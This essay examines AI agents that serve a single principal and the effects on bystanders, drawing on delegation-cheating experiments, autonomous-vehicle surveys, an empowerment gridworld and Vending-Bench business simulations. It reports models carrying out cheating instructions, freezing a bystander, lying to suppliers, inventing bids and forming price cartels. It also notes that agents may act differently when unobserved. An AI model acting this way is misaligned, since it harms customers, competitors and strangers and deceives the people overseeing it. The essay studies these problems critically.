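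For each dollar a person declares, they lose 35 cents and the Red Cross gains 35 cents. If both terms are linear and the caring factor for the Red Cross is below 1, someone who cared only about who got the money would declare nothing. Someone with a factor of 0.3 who declares everything must value honesty, or paying what they owe, at 24.5 cents or more per dollar declared. If Robbie had never considered that Harriet might care about honesty, he could explain her full declaration only by a factor of at least 1. If he inferred a factor above 1, he would then give the Red Cross the rest of her money.

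In both games, people could also write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions in the die game asked for some cheating, by the principals' own account, and there was no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The bigger difference was in what happened next. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. (The machines were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now long superseded.)

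This matters more to Harriet's neighbours than the percentages for any particular model. When someone powerful needs help to harm strangers, the strangers have some protection because some of the people asked to help will refuse. Robbie removes that protection if he has only Harriet's utility function, because he will never refuse on his own account. Her neighbours then depend entirely on her concern for them.

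People may also seek out agents that don't refuse. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals pick an agent after seeing what each candidate had reported. Principals preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

Delegation can also make people less selfish. In 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported that people cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance than when they made each decision themselves, apparently because they thought less about the immediate reward for being selfish. So a principal who states her preferences in a calm moment could be more considerate than she would be in traffic. But people in the Köbis experiments also gave their instructions in advance, so planning ahead is not enough if the interface lets them avoid thinking about what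 they are asking for.

### The car people would buy

A self-driving car is a machine that acts for one person and can hurt others. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans what such a car should do if it could save several pedestrians only by killing its passenger. They ran six online surveys of 182 to 451 people each.

In the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), the median answer for the most moral programming was 85. But only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. On average, people still rated the sacrifice as moral when they imagined a family member in the car with them.

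People were less keen to buy a self-driving car that minimised deaths than to have others use one. Those who imagined riding with a family member gave a median likelihood of 19 out of 100 for buying such a car, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. In another survey, people divided 100 points between algorithms on each of three measures. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for how comfortable people were with other cars having it, but 33 for how likely they were to buy it.

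These answers fit Harsanyi's distinction between moral and personal preferences. People count everybody's life roughly equally when asked what is moral, but count their own life for more when asked what they would buy. If Harriet prefers a car that would let ten pedestrians die to save her, and she values each of their lives at *a* times her own, then 10*a* is less than 1, so *a* is below 0.1. If her sister is also in the car and Harriet values her sister's life as much as her own, the limit rises to 0.2. These limits are near or below the bottom of the range that the dictator games suggested for money. An agent with Harriet's personal utility function would buy the car that protects her, while an agent that went by what she said was moral would buy the one that saves the pedestrians.

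Harriet might reasonably want everyone to have cars that minimise deaths, since other people's cars would then be safer for her when she is a pedestrian. But if her own car minimised deaths, it would mostly protect other people, and it would do so by protecting her less. As with the thousand donors and the poor village, an agreement that bound everybody could suit them all better than leaving each person to choose.

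But the people in the surveys didn't want such a law. Even where a car would save ten lives, average agreement with legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it led people to keep driving themselves. They also say the gap might not last, because they ran the surveys in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car.

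### An assistant and a bystander

Harriet knows that her car might hit someone, but Robbie could harm people she has never considered. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a small version of this. On a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander each tried to reach targets while an assistant helped the user by moving boxes that blocked the way.

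Yang and colleagues trained the assistant in two ways. One version worked out what the user was trying to reach and helped with that. The other knew nothing about the user's aims and maximised the user's "empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's next few actions and the state they lead to:

E = I(actions; resulting state)

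If a person is equally likely to make any of four moves, and each leads to a different square, E is 2 bits. If a box traps them so that no move changes their position, E is 0. In the experiments, the assistant looked three steps ahead.

The bystander's empowerment was in neither objective. Yang and colleagues compared it with what the bystander would have had if the assistant had acted at random. Each percentage below is the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less:

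| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander, because one that could move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in anybody's way. But an assistant that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander did so whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to wander, so it had less reason to freeze him.

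In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box, but it left him there because the user never needed to go to that corner. This is a smaller-scale version of Russell's example of the passerby with the heart attack. A very small caring factor would have been enough to free the bystander, provided that moving the box hardly delayed the user. In the layouts with freezing, the factor would have to be larger because the user gained something from the harm.

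Yang and colleagues tried this in effect, by training an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had left the bystander worse off. The new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets. The sum is a special case of

J = J_U + λ J_B

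with λ = 1, where J_U and J_B are the two people's empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting for less. Yang and colleagues say that there is no obviously correct weight. According to the containment argument, there is one for an agent with a single principal, namely whatever weight the user gives the bystander. However, the simulated user was a route-planning program that cared only about its own targets, so its λ would have been 0, and the bystander would have stayed in the corner.

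### Agents told to make money

AI companies and their testers have also put language models in charge of small businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year.

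That is very different from a person's utility function. If Harriet owned the machine, she would want money as a means to other things, and she would probably mind if Robbie cheated a customer to get it. The agent in the test is more like one acting for someone who cares only about their bank balance. The test shows what other people can expect if the instructions leave out the principal's concern for them.

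Several models treated others badly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for ChatGPT 5.2. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 also organised a price cartel and misdirected its competitors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor was quoting a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

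Claude Opus 5 later reached an average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the test, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a simulated San Francisco street. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored refunds. The three models could email each other under pseudonyms, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

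Customers in these tests paid more when the models kept to a cartel and less when a model broke one. Cheating on a cartel benefits the public, so the number of broken agreements is a poor measure of how much a model would harm people outside the deal, though a better measure of how far its partners could trust it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and made less money. Andon Labs also found none of the deception it had seen in the earlier models. All the models had the same goal, so something else must explain the difference in behaviour, most obviously how Anthropic trained Opus 4.8.

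Training can also make an agent too generous. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that staff persuaded it to give them discount codes and that it gave some items away. Customers benefited, but not because the shop's owner cared about them. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to whatever people asked.

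### Where an assistant's concern comes from

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system is "directly aligned" if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever that does to anyone else, and "socially aligned" if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking account of everyone it affects. A directly aligned system gives weight to other people only to the extent that its operator is altruistic.

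In one example, Mark builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it also makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because it did something he didn't want. If he finds out and carries on, the system is directly aligned but fails at social alignment. The public is just as polarised either way, but a better understanding of Mark would help only in the first case.

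The assistants that companies sell today aren't designed to serve only the wishes of the people they act for. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude acts on from everyone else it deals with. If Claude negotiates for somebody, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent their interests. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document for its own models, ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of developers and users, who can't override its rule against illegal actions.

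These rules apply whoever the user is. Claude is supposed to be considerate to Harriet's neighbours even if she is cruel, whereas a Robbie that maximised her utility would not be. If she is unusually kind, Robbie might give away most of her fortune, which Claude would not do unless she asked. An assistant's good treatment of third parties is therefore little evidence for the containment argument, because its concern for them may not come from the user. The cartels on Vending-Bench are little evidence against the argument, since those models were not maximising anyone's full utility function either.

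Köbis and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on rules that don't come from the principal. They added warnings to the instructions that principals had written, while the principals' preferences stayed the same. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced cheating somewhat. The most effective warning was a sentence after the principal's own words forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. The researchers found this discouraging, because somebody has to write a separate prohibition for each kind of task.

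Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that direct and social alignment would be the same if the operator were perfectly altruistic. But they add that she would become a dictator if society's preferences changed or she had misunderstood them, since nobody could correct her. Harriet's neighbours had this problem in the drought, even though she meant well.

Social alignment is also difficult because people in a society disagree about what they want. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow showed that no general method of combining people's rankings into one for society can meet a few reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. Korinek and Balwit therefore require a system to respect only the rankings that society agrees on. If society agrees that A is better than both B and C but can't agree on B and C, a socially aligned system never chooses B or C when it could choose A, though it may follow its operator's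 wishes between B and C. Society would agree that Robbie shouldn't sabotage aircraft, but it might well disagree about how to share the reservoir, and on that question he would still do what Harriet wanted.

### What to add to loyalty

Russell thinks a loyal Robbie needs rules, just as people do, but doubts that rules would be enough. He considers strict liability, under which Harriet pays for any harm Robbie does, as dog owners do in most American states if their dog bites a child. Suppose delaying the secretary-general's plane is worth 6 units of utility to an unscrupulous Harriet, the penalty is 50, and the chance of being caught is 20 percent. The expected penalty is 10, so Robbie leaves the plane alone. But if he can cut the chance of being caught to 5 percent by taking precautions that reduce her utility by 1, her expected loss is 0.05 × 50 + 1 = 3.5, and he delays the plane.

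Raising the penalty to 200 would deter Robbie again, because the expected cost would be 11, but it would also make hiding more valuable. Reducing the chance of being caught from 5 to 1 percent saves Harriet 2 when the penalty is 50 and 8 when it is 200. The more capable Robbie is, the less he has to spend on hiding, so heavier penalties might mainly lead to better-hidden crimes.

Some of what he does may not be a crime. Russell's Robbie cuts into the supermarket queue whenever he can. A few people do this already, but a machine would find far more opportunities, and millions of machines could make life intolerable without breaking any law. Russell imagines legislators passing hundreds of new laws a day to keep up. People mostly leave such loopholes alone, Russell says, because they understand the moral principles behind the laws or aren't clever enough to find the loopholes. Robbie is clever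 enough, and if Harriet doesn't care about the principles, he has no reason not to exploit the loopholes.

The alternative is a robot that counts everybody equally, and Russell describes what happens when Harriet buys one, called Robbie. She comes home very hungry after a long day without lunch and asks for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need his help more urgently, so he is leaving and she should cook for herself. She may be proud of him, but she paid a lot of money for a robot that has left her to help others. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and the people in Somalia would get no help from it either.

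Russell calls this the Somalia problem, and the car surveys suggest that it is real. People approved of a car that would sacrifice them and wanted others to have it, but they didn't want to buy it themselves. A robot has to be somewhat loyal to be sold, and it may have to be very loyal. If utility is logarithmic in income, a few dollars' worth of help matters a hundred times as much to somebody living on $500 a year as to Harriet if she earns $50,000. Robbie will then stay and cook for her only if he gives a Somali stranger less than a hundredth of the weight he gives her, a caring factor below 0.01. That is far lower than the factors from the dictator games, though not very different from what her donations implied.

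A Robbie who maximised Harriet's utility would not have this problem, because he would go to Somalia only if she preferred that he went. This is the best commercial argument for a single-principal agent, but it also means that people in Somalia might never get help from one.

Russell suggests a few compromises. Robbie could owe Harriet an amount of loyalty that depends on what she paid for him, and society could pay her when it wanted him to help somebody else. Robots would also coordinate so that they didn't all arrive in Somalia at once, and Robbie might not need to go. Paying Harriet works even if she is selfish, since she would then care about helping the Somalis only for the money. But somebody else has to be willing to pay and Harriet has to want the money, and the owner of the world's most powerful agent may not need it.

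Other writers would limit an agent's loyalty by law without making it impartial. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their principals when that was advantageous. The agent itself would have a legal duty to obey the law, much as companies have legal duties although they are not human. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current systems can read the laws and reason about them.

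This answers Russell's objection to liability, at least in principle. Under strict liability, Robbie weighs the expected fine against what Harriet gains, and the expected fine falls when he is less likely to be caught. An agent that really treats the law as a limit won't delay the plane even if nobody could ever find out. It would also refuse to join a price-fixing cartel, even if refusing lost it money. Harriet might still buy such an agent, since it would do ordinary tasks such as cooking her dinner and refuse only those that could have sent her to prison if she had done them herself. Training it would be difficult, because a developer would have to make sure that it obeys the law when it isn't being watched, and tests mostly show how it behaves when it is.

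The law also leaves a lot out. It doesn't stop Robbie from jumping the queue, and in most American states it wouldn't require him to help a stranger who is having a heart attack. The neighbours would be safe from theft, but if Harriet legally owned the reservoir, the law might let her keep all the water. They would get more than the law gave them only if she cared about them.

Law-following agents would also protect other people only if the principal doesn't control the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors want agents to respect core parts of constitutional law as well as criminal law, which should make it harder for a principal to seize power with their help. But some principals already have that power. In Belgium, a law-following agent would have held Leopold II to what parliament allowed, but in the Congo Free State he made the laws himself by decree.
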